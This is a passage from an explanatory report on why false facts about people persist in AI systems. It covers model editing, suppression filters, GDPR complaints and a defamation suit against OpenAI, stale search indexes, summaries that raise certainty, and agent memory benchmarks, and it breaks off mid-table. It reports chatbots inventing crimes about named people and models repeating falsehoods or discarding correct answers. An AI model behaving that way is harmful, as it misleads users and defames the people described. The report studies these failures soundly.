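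Recent work is still trying to solve this. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out which further edits a change requires, and it treats logical consequences as the hardest of the six tests. The approach resembles truth maintenance and has the same weakness, which is that someone has to supply the rules. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tries writing the same edit into more than one layer. It tests this on GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion weights, using 240 questions where the edited fact comes first in the chain and 359 where it comes second. GPT-J is much smaller than the models people now use, so it is hard to know how much of this research carries over to them.

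### Supplying the right fact, or blocking the answer

In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the best method put the new fact in front of the question and left the weights unchanged. The model can then reason from that text, much as Gracia's models nearly always chose the right version of a law once a label identified the correction. Cohen and colleagues still saw "ample room for improvement".

The system has to retrieve the correction whenever a question calls for it. If a landlord asks about Keller by name, a search for "Keller" would find it. If someone asks which of the agency's translators speak Turkish, the system may not retrieve it, and the model then answers from its weights and lists her among the agency's staff. The computing required also grows with use, because every question needs a search and the model has to process the extra text.

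Suppression is a cruder method, in which a filter checks the question or the finished answer against a list and the system refuses or leaves something out. In December 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The block stopped the false claims, but it also stopped any true statement that named these men or anyone who shared their names.

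A filter can target the claim instead of the name, but then it has to recognise the claim in every wording and language. Staufer warns that filters may not be enough to prevent leaks.

### Models made from the faulty one

A company that wants a model for letting agents will probably *fine-tune* an existing one, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and save the result as a separate set of weights. If the original weights are *W* and fine-tuning changes them by *D*, the new model is *W* + *D*. If the original developer then corrects the false debt with an edit *E*, its own model becomes *W* + *E*, but the letting agents' model is still *W* + *D*, with the false debt inside *W*.

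Its owner would have to hear about the correction and add *E* too. Even *W* + *D* + *E* might not work, because ROME computes its key and value from the rest of the network, which fine-tuning has changed. If the company stored *D* separately, it could apply *D* to the corrected model instead, though it would need to test the combination.

*Distillation*, in which a new and usually smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers, breaks the link more completely. The new model's matrices often differ in size from the original's, so nobody can add *E* to them. The developer has to work out a new edit or distil again.

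In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) used distillation to train fresh models to imitate ones that had been through unlearning. The removed abilities were much harder to revive in the fresh models, which had copied the answers without the hidden traces of those abilities. A variant came close to the robustness of full retraining with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. That is still far too much computing to correct one person's furniture debt, but a developer could save up corrections and make them together.

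Suppression doesn't affect models derived from downloaded weights, because the filter runs on the provider's servers and isn't part of the weights. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the one they started from, so a developer could use these entries to find some of the models derived from its own. But naming the original is voluntary, and models that companies keep private won't be listed.

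### Two complaints against OpenAI

noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, has twice complained to regulators that ChatGPT breaks the GDPR's accuracy principle. It filed the first complaint in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, who turned out to be its founder. Max Schrems confirmed this to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him, and he asked OpenAI to correct it. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that it couldn't. It could block answers to prompts with his name, but only by blocking everything else about him as well. It also didn't disclose where the wrong date came from. noyb asked the Austrian regulator to investigate, to order OpenAI to comply, and to impose a fine. AI News quotes OpenAI's position that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

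The Austrian regulator tried to settle the dispute over the date, which a clerk could have corrected in a minute in an ordinary database. It then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. The case went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, and reached a complaints unit there in January 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. It was still pending that December.

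In the second, much more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that the answer mixed these false claims with true details, including his home town and the number of his sons. A neighbour who recognised those details might well have believed the rest. When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he got a standard reply.

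noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asked for a fine, and for a temporary restriction on the use of his data while the investigation runs. By then OpenAI had released a model that searches the web, which noyb accepts may make the answer less likely to recur. A web search supplies better facts when someone asks, but it doesn't establish whether the old story is still in the weights. The requested fine-tuning might not settle that either, given how often removed facts return.

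This case also moved to Ireland. In November 2026 noyb still listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. By the spring of 2026, Italy's was the only European regulator to have published a final decision covering the months after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Forum suggests that transferring cases to Ireland may have stalled them.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

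American courts handle the same problem through defamation law, which requires claimants to show more than a false statement. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found this out within about an hour and a half and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

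A state trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several independent grounds. The court found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and OpenAI tells users that answers may be wrong. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Nor had he shown that it knew the statement was false or acted recklessly, as he had to do because he was a public figure. He had also suffered no actual loss and had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

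The ruling binds no other court, and the facts favoured OpenAI. Ms Keller would have a stronger case if a landlord believed a chatbot's answer and refused her a home because of it. She is also a private person, so she would not have to prove knowledge or recklessness to establish liability. If she had already written to OpenAI, the company would find it harder to argue that it didn't know. But American courts offer little to someone whose false record has not yet hurt them, as with the warnings in TransUnion's files.

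### What happens to a correction request in 2026

In an article for SCL, a society for technology lawyers, Tony McChrystal describes what usually happens when people ask AI providers to remove or correct information about them. OpenAI has a privacy portal where people can ask it to remove their data from ChatGPT's answers, and it handles these requests by suppressing the information. Other providers offer feedback buttons or short forms, which often lead to a temporary block on one phrasing or to a polite acknowledgement. Some providers treat even a formal request for rectification as a request to suppress an answer, and the same claim can return when someone words the question differently. McChrystal advises clients to save the exact prompt, the full answer, the date and the name of the tool, because the same question may get a different answer a week later. He runs a firm that manages people's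 online reputations and sells help with this problem, and he gives no figures for how often requests succeed.

OpenAI has explained its limits in more detail to the Irish regulator. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns someone who wanted a copy of all the personal data used to train OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions of the person. Its search for this person's identifier found nothing. OpenAI offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The person had objected to an earlier reply but did not answer the regulator's last letter, so the regulator closed the case as settled 19 months after the complaint.

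This offer would do little for Ms Keller. The false page gives her name and a debt, but probably not her email address. A filter on her name would also remove her namesake's pages, and it would not change the current model.

Regulators don't excuse companies because compliance is difficult. The ChatGPT task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejects technical impossibility as a reason for not complying with the GDPR (EDPB, 2024). It says that warning users about possible errors is helpful but not enough, because they are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about a person as fact. British guidance, as McChrystal summarises it, recognises that rights are harder to fulfil when data is embedded in a model's parameters, but still holds companies to their obligations. Sweden's regulator has been more specific about remedies. According to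 *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), it recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review, none of which changes the model's weights.

Li and colleagues also warn against pursuing accuracy alone, because as models make fewer mistakes, people check them less and become more likely to believe the mistakes that remain. For example, a chatbot's false claim that Holmen had been convicted would be more dangerous if the chatbot were right about nearly everyone else.

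Developers defend suppression mostly on practical grounds. A filter takes effect at once for everyone, and the developer can withdraw it just as quickly. Retraining for each request would be impractical, and both editing and unlearning can damage other answers without reliably removing the old one. On the published evidence, suppression is reasonable for the first days after a complaint, but much weaker as a permanent answer to someone like Schrems, who wanted ChatGPT to give his real birthday and was offered only a block on all information about him.

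Part of the disagreement is about whether a model's weights contain personal data at all. The Hamburg and Danish regulators have argued that they don't, because the weights record statistical relations between tokens. If that is right, only the model's answers need to be accurate, and a working filter would satisfy the law. The European board holds that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that companies must assess whether someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means. Research on unlearning suggests that filters are not a reliable way to prevent this, since researchers keep finding new ways to get facts back out of models. A regulator could use the same methods to test a remedy, for example by asking about Ms Keller in 50 different wordings before closing the case.

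## Errors passed along by retrieval, summaries and readers, from 2023

Changing what a model has learned is unreliable, so developers often give it current documents instead. Microsoft and OpenAI connected their chatbots to web search in 2023, and many companies now let a model search their own files. A correction then helps only if the system finds the corrected version and every later step uses it.

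Suppose the court register has finally withdrawn the debt it listed under Ms Keller's name, and a landlord asks a letting agency's chatbot about her. The false debt can still get through at four points:

- *The stored copy.* The chatbot searches a copy of the register from last week.
- *The search.* The copy is current and holds both the old entry and the notice withdrawing it, but the search ranks the old entry first.
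- *The summary.* A model shortens "possible match, date of birth not checked" to "has a court debt".
- *The next step.* A second model writes the reply from that summary and treats the debt as a fact.

### Old copies and searches without dates

A search system answers quickly by keeping copies of documents in an *index*, so a correction reaches it only when it fetches the document again. Website owners can use an instruction called Cache-Control to state how long others may reuse a copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI search services follow this instruction. The researchers put unguessable codes in the text of their own web pages, asked a service for one code, and then asked for another from the same page. If the service answered correctly without visiting the page again, it had kept a copy.

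OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused copies fetched for other users and largely ignored the page owner's instruction. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, and users could not see how old the copy was. The services also stored the results of failed visits, so a page could stay out of answers after its owner had repaired it. A day's delay is still much shorter than the 18 months a correction may take to reach a newly trained model. But a company that indexes its own files once a quarter could give outdated answers for three months.

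Even a current index can return the wrong version. Many systems turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, that represent their meaning. They then rank the passages by how closely each passage *d* matches the question *q*:

score(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|).

The formula for similarity search has no term for the date. Two versions of a law that differ in one number have nearly identical embeddings, so a search may rank either one first. The language encoders that produce the embeddings don't make up for this because, as *TEMPS* (2026) points out, they were not trained to distinguish between times. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agents' memories, similarity search led to an outdated answer for 53 percent of questions.

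*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that similarity alone gives a legal search system no principled way to choose between versions of a law. Always picking the newest version would also be wrong, since someone who asks what the law was in 1999 needs the text that applied then. The system would need a record of which legal event brought each version into force and which ended it.

A correction notice may also be harder to find than the error. The question "Does Anna Keller have a court debt?" resembles "Anna Keller, court debt, €1,900" more closely than it resembles "Entry 4471 withdrawn, wrong person". *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) addresses this problem in a chatbot that stores its users' corrections as new documents. Its method adjusts the wording of each correction so that searches find it. With this method, 73.4 percent of new answers took the correction into account, as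 judged by a model.

### What models do with outdated documents

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases of reversed official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They asked each model a question without documents. If it answered correctly, they asked the question again with one genuine but outdated document.

In a test with about 50 questions per model, an outdated document made a Llama model abandon 30 percent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 percent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5 knew nearly all the answers, but it still abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials, so they follow most of what they read whether or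 not it still applies.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested 50 old documents, changing only whether the question was dated before or after the rule was reversed. The date alone made little difference to the answers. But when the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched in 47 cases when this information came in a sentence and in all 50 when it came in a small table. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may make better use of the date alone.

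A real search usually returns several documents. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models the documents needed to answer 144 questions and then added misleading ones.

| Documents in front of the model | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the right answer | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated ones added | 64.6% | 63.9% |
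| Outdated ones and ones that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| Those, plus invented claims and old claims with new dates | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated documents did much less damage here than in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. The models and questions were different, but the most likely reason is that the right document was also present. If so, finding the corrected version matters more than keeping out every old one.

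The models also relied heavily on documents' dates and web domains. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web domains of correct and false documents lowered it by 23.6 points. A site that republishes an old page under a new date can therefore make outdated errors look current.

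The available defences help only partly. Ahmed and colleagues ranked search results by date as well as relevance, which cut the rate of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move the outdated document up the ranking. Hu and colleagues had a model judge each document before answering. In the fourth setting of the table, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 percent but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8 to 19.8 percent.

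A system can find the correction and still give a wrong answer. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) ran tests with an update to an older text, using a search that ranked the right update first every time, and the failure came after the search. Hu and colleagues found that leading models connected to web search failed mostly because other documents misled them after they had retrieved what they needed. The tests also go out of date. Of the faulty reference answers that Hu and colleagues found in their own questions, 86 percent were faulty because the world or the web page had changed.

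### Summaries that lose the doubt

To save compute, pipelines often have a model condense long documents before passing them on. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original. It found a change in 12.5 to 75.3 percent of the outputs, depending on the model and the task, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist had listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

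The human raters in the study agreed only weakly with one another about certainty, but the judging model matched their average view better than a typical rater did. People also exaggerate claims, and earlier research suggests they do so with about 30 percent of scientific findings that pass through the media. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese videos removed mainly conversational hedges and left formal ones largely intact.

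The lost words show the next reader what to check. A caseworker may compare dates of birth after reading "possible match", but has no reason to after reading "has a court debt". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) reports that automatic checks found only about half of the missing hedges and attributions. It proposes a certainty field that the system must fill in whenever it writes a note.

Losing the source makes an error harder to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared models that had kept the source of a result with models that had only an imprecise note of it. When asked "are you sure?", the models with the source worked out the answer again, while those with only the note repeated the wrong value or declined to answer.

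### Multiplying the accuracy of each step

A common way to estimate how errors build up is to multiply the accuracies of the steps. If each of five steps is right 95 percent of the time, the estimate for the whole chain is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77.

The product is the chance that all five steps are right if each step is 95 percent accurate when every earlier step is right. Developers more often measure the steps separately, and multiplying those figures assumes that the steps fail independently. Treating the product as the chance of a right final answer also assumes that no later step corrects a mistake or makes it irrelevant.

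Recovery is easy to add. Let *p* be the chance that the text is right before a step, *a* the chance that the step leaves right text right, and *r* the chance that it turns wrong text into right text. After the step, the chance is

*p*′ = *a* × *p* + *r* × (1 − *p*).

With *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0, this gives 0.77 after five steps and approaches zero as the chain gets longer. If each step repairs one error in five (*r* = 0.2), the result is 0.85 after five steps and never falls below 0.80.

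Errors with a common cause also change the result. Suppose the index holds an outdated page for 5 percent of questions, and all five steps use that page and fail on those questions but make no other mistakes. Each step is right 95 percent of the time, and so is the whole chain, because the steps all fail on the same questions.

Checking models against each other fails when their errors share a cause. If three models answer independently with 95 percent accuracy and the majority wins, the majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. If their errors all come from reading the same outdated page, the majority is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the unanimous vote makes the wrong answer look well supported.

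The paraphrasing experiment allows a rough test of the formula. One of the models, Claude 4.5 (H), raised the certainty of 20 percent of the medical sentences in a single paraphrase. If each further paraphrase had an independent 20 percent chance of doing this to a sentence, 67 percent of the sentences would have become more certain after five. Belem and colleagues measured 40 percent, so the distortion built up, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Some sentences were probably much easier to distort than others, and a later paraphrase can also restore some of the doubt that an earlier one removed.

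### When a later step changes the answer

The recovery rate *r* combines whether a later step changes the answer it receives with whether the new answer is right. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) separate the two. They call the first "detection", although they can observe only that the answer changed, which may also happen by chance.

They tested five models on mathematics and science questions with known answers. In one set-up, three copies of a model answered, then read one another's answers and revised their own over further rounds. In the other, a single model reviewed its own answer. The table shows four of the debates.

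| Model and questions | Answers changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Accuracy, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 11.9% | 94% | 42.0% to 33.0% |
| gpt-4.1, hard mathematics | 9.2% | 79% | 75.9% to 74.9% |
| gpt-4.1, competition mathematics | 21.0% | 84% | 36.7% to 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate science | 1.7% | 53% | 68.6% to 74.1% |

In each of the 14 combinations of model, questions and set-up, between 53 and 94 percent of the changed answers were wrong. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that adding agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy unless that share falls.

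On the competition problems, accuracy rose by 8.5 points even though 84 percent of the changed answers were wrong. This is possible because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy, which depends on how many wrong answers become right compared with how many right ones become wrong. Most of the gain came in the first exchange, perhaps because a model with a wrong answer could adopt the answer of the other two.

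Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2 percent of changes turn a right answer wrong, but their results suggest far more. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate science questions, it changed 21.65 percent of them, and 34 percent of the changes ended in the right answer. That should have raised its accuracy by about 7.4 points, but accuracy fell by 2 points. About 9.4 percent of all answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, which is more than 40 percent of the changes. Unreadable answers may explain part of this gap but hardly all of it.

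The experiments are still a good reason not to judge a checker by how often it objects, because a checker that changes many answers may be fixing errors or adding them. The models were old by 2026 and ran without extended reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems.

### Falsehoods inside routine tasks

A later step may fail to correct an error in its input even when the model has the knowledge to do so. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One was to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", although the car reached customers in 2012. When asked this directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out the wrong date. When the same request came with a literature review to write, a format to follow and an instruction to stick to the task, the model repeated the wrong date in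 its text.

The eight models corrected 80 to 99 percent of the false claims when given them in isolation. When the claims a model had corrected later appeared inside a task, it failed to correct between 19 percent (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90 percent (GPT-5.1) of them.

These rates overstate how often a single request fails, because Chen, Lin and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each task and counted a claim if it got through even once. If its failures were independent, a model that fails on 20 percent of requests would fail at least once in ten tries about 89 percent of the time. The effect was still large in a separate test with one full task prompt per claim. Six models accepted the falsehood without reservation in 4 to 60 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent for the bare request.

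The wording of the task accounts for much of it. Background about the user, such as being a graduate student, made almost no difference on its own. A length limit raised full acceptance by an average of 8.9 points, and a mild instruction to stick to the task raised it by 10.1 points. Some prompts came close to telling the models not to object, with phrases like "no disclaimers needed". Prompts inside a pipeline are often similar, because the next program is built to take 50 words in a fixed format and has no place for an objection. The finding therefore matters for pipelines even if the models were only following instructions.

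The title's claim that the models "know" is less well supported. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned the false passages about the same low probability inside a task as outside it, with a correlation of 0.96. This shows that the task did not change how the model processed the passages, but not that the model had identified them as false, since true statements can be improbable too.

An added instruction to check facts led Qwen to correct 20.5 percent of the claims it had let through, but didn't help a Llama model. Adjusting Qwen's internal activity towards correction raised the figure to 58.2 percent, but its score on a general reasoning test fell from 77.6 to 61.0 percent.

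### Reviewers who trust the output

Many organisations make a person the last step in an AI pipeline. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that flagged important events. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without a computer.

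Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced group rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

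The reviewer's recovery rate in the formula is lowest when the output looks finished and the reviewer can't see the original. A reviewer who forms a view from the source before reading the model's version is more likely to notice differences, but doing so uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

### After readers learn the truth

A false statement can keep affecting people's reasoning after they have read and understood the correction. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert named this the *continued influence effect* in 1994. Their participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a storage closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants still blamed the paint when they explained the thick smoke, even when they could recall the correction. The effect was weaker when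 a message offered another cause, such as evidence of arson.

If a correction removes a claim without replacing it, readers may fill the gap with what they read first. Ms Keller's caseworker would probably find "the debt belongs to another Anna Keller" easier to use than "the debt entry has been deleted".

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky's meta-analysis (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections removed most of the false statement's influence but not all of it. The remaining effect was small on average, a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well if people had met the falsehood several times, if it came from a credible source, or if the correction came late. They worked better when the source of the error issued them. Most of these studies tested the correction soon after people had read it, so they provide little evidence about the many readers who never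 see one.

### A line that disappeared from the *Sacramento Bee*

In April 2026 the *Sacramento Bee*, a newspaper owned by the American publisher McClatchy, used the company's AI tool to make a new version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". According to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, one sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The reporters behind the original story reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake, which they would not have made themselves.

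When someone noticed, the newspaper removed the line without publishing a correction, which CJR says appears to breach McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's head of local news, maintains instead that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor made the change because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one statement. Even if he is right, some readers may have attributed the statement to the wrong woman, and the newspaper gave them no way to find out.

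The *New York Times* published a correction for a similar mistake. One of its articles had attributed a quotation to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI tool's summary of his views. The newspaper explained where the false quotation came from and said the reporter should have checked it. Such a correction reaches only people who return to the article or hear about it elsewhere. But it gives them the true explanation and comes from the source of the error, two of the conditions under which corrections work best.

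A published correction also helps software. Without one, a search service that stored the *Bee*'s first version and later fetches the second has two texts and no explanation of why they differ. The larger models tested by Ahmed and colleagues handled almost every outdated document correctly once the prompt stated when the document had stopped applying. A dated correction note can provide that information.

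## Finding and re-deriving stale memories in AI agents

Correcting a news article doesn't change the notes AI agents have already made about it. Agents also keep notes on what people tell them and how earlier tasks went, and they write new notes based on existing ones.

A common design for agent memory has four steps. After a conversation, a language model writes a note. It then compares the note with older ones and either merges it into one of them or stores it separately. Later, the system retrieves relevant notes and uses them to answer questions.

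Suppose the benefits office gives Ms Keller's caseworker an agent with such a memory. The agent reads the false register entry and notes that she has a court debt. A week later it infers from this note that her claims need extra documents and that she tends to leave things out, and it saves each conclusion as a new note. A clerk then corrects the first note. The other two don't mention a debt, and if the agent never stored what they came from, nothing connects them to the correction. The next search for "Keller" returns both of them unchanged, along with the corrected note.

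Most tests of agent memory use *stale* notes, which were right when the agent wrote them but later became wrong. The note about Ms Keller's debt was wrong from the start, but correcting either kind of note requires the same detection and repair.

### The cyclist with a broken leg

A user tells an assistant that she likes cycling to work every day and asks what gear to buy. Months later, she asks how to recover after breaking her leg playing basketball. She doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning her commute by bike. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *implicit conflict*, in which a later remark makes an earlier memory wrong without contradicting it.

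Their test, published in May 2026, has 400 scenarios buried in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half require reasoning from one fact to another, as from the leg to the commute. Each scenario has three kinds of question. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model they evaluated.

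| Question | What a good answer does | Same fact | Different fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | Says that this has changed | 92% | 69% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Rejects the assumption | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Leaves out the bike without a reminder | 71% | 55% |

The average is 55.2 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for the next best model and 15.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Gemini nearly always identified an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it usually answered as if the same fact were still true when the question assumed it was. People's requests often contain such assumptions, so the direct question is probably the least realistic of the three.

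Adding a memory system didn't reliably help. Five such systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1 and 17.8 percent, while the model alone scored 8.7 percent. LightMem, the best of them, retrieved the new remark for 67.8 percent of the planning questions, but 78.6 percent of the answers failed even when the model was given that remark. The failures often began when LightMem stored the remark. The outdated memory was among its top three candidates for comparison in 60.5 percent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3 percent of these old memories as needing an update.

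Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem. When new information arrives, it decides which older memories are still usable, including those about related parts of the person's life. A broken leg, for example, prompts a check of commuting habits. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. But it answered only 32 percent of the planning questions correctly when the new information concerned the same fact as the old memory, and 43 percent when it concerned a different fact.

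Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. An agent that overwrote the home address on this evidence would be making an inference error. In the cyclist example, the leg will heal, so the assistant should set the cycling memory aside for a while rather than delete it.

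### Updated memory, outdated plans

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, examined why planning questions are hard. In their example, a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, but the assistant's draft of weekend ideas still assumes they live in Seattle. A second model can catch this by listing the draft's assumptions about the user and checking each against memory. GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption in 88 percent of answers to direct questions and in all answers to questions that took the old fact for granted. It found the assumption in only 38 percent of open-ended plans, because a list of hikes doesn't state where the user lives.

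Sun and He's system, published in August 2026, also works in the opposite direction. It lists what has changed about the user and checks the draft against each change, even if the draft doesn't mention it. If the draft doesn't fit, a model rewrites it. On the STALE scenarios this raised the score from 39.5 percent for the unchecked drafts to 73.6 percent, 5 points above an earlier version of the system. The judging model that Chao and colleagues used gave almost the same result, 73.8 percent. These scores are still only loosely comparable with Gemini's 55.2 percent, because Sun and He used a different model to write the drafts and gave it selected passages instead of the whole history.

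They also report 87.9 percent for a variant that saw all three questions about a scenario together. They treat this figure as an upper bound because the direct question can then reveal that something has changed. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the ordinary version brought no improvement.

Checking every answer inconveniences users whose circumstances haven't changed. The full system rewrote 80 percent of answers in conversations without any conflict, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version limited to repairs rewrote 3 percent of them and still scored 72.3 percent on STALE. Sun and He chose that version after seeing results, so the figure may be slightly inflated, but most people would probably prefer the repair-only version to an assistant that keeps asking them to confirm details that haven't changed.

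### Five changes to a stored conclusion

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the memory system missed a change or detected it but derived the wrong new value. Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured these two errors separately in *MemShift* (November 2026). They generated a year of emails, chats, calendar entries and other records for invented people, and had a model derive 48 items from each person's records. Forty-two are facts that the model can read directly, such as an employer or a task's due date. The other six depend on the person's own definitions. For example, an "important contact" is anyone with whom the person has had at least a certain number of one-off meetings within a certain number of days.

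At the end of the ninth month, Xu and colleagues apply one of five changes:

| Change | Example | What the memory should do |
|---|---|---|
| Source revision | A meeting moves to another week | Derive the item again from the revised records |
| Deletion | Someone deletes a contact card | Say that there is no record |
| Redefinition | "Important" now takes four meetings instead of three | Derive the item again from the same records |
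| Writer switch | A different model takes over the memory | Keep the item |
| Export | The person moves the memory to another product | Keep the item |

The last three changes add no text that a memory system could recognise as an update. After a redefinition, every calendar entry is still correct, but the stored list of important contacts may be wrong. For the first three changes, Xu and colleagues compare copies of the same invented year that differ only in the change. They set the correct answers before writing any text and use a program for scoring, so the results don't depend on a model's judgement.

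### Separating detection from repair

For the items whose right answer has changed, Xu and colleagues define three numbers:

- *m*, the missed share, is the proportion of changed items that the memory did not mark as out of date.
- *r*, the repair rate, is the proportion of correct answers among the items that it marked and derived again.
- *a* is the proportion of correct answers among the items that it did not mark.

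*a* can be above zero because a memory may write a fresh item when a new record arrives, even if it never noticed that the old item was wrong. The share of changed items that the memory gets right, which they call Update, is

Update = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*.

Suppose 200 items have changed and the memory misses 50 of them, so *m* = 0.25. It derives the other 150 again and gets 60 right, so *r* = 0.4. Of the 50 that it missed, 5 happen to be right, so *a* = 0.1. Then

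Update = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325,

or 65 items out of 200. If the memory missed nothing but repaired no better, the result would rise only to 40 percent. Perfect repair with the same missed share would raise it to 77.5 percent. The formula also shows that going from no detection at all to perfect detection is worth *r* − *a*, so if the repairs are worse than what the memory would have given anyway, noticing a change lowers the score.

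Xu and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a memory in which they could switch detection on or off and choose the method of repair. With detection off, the memory marked none of the redefinitions (*m* = 1), and 7.5 percent of the changed definition items were right. With detection on, the memory detected nearly all the changes and prompted the model to derive each item again, and 6.7 percent were right. The scores are almost equal, but a developer would have to fix detection in the first case and repair in the second.

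Xu and colleagues then replaced the model's repairs with exact recomputation, and the memory with detection got every changed-definition item right. The model had to read a selection of records as text, count each person's meetings, leave out those too long ago and apply the threshold. Exact recomputation does this with fixed rules that read names and dates from labelled fields. Xu and colleagues wrote these rules and also used them to produce the answer key, so this result shows the most that repair could achieve.

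A more practical option is for the model to turn each one-sentence definition into a program, which the memory runs whenever something changes. Over all changed items, including the easy ones, the results after a redefinition were:

| How the memory derives the new value | Detection off | Detection on |
|---|---|---|
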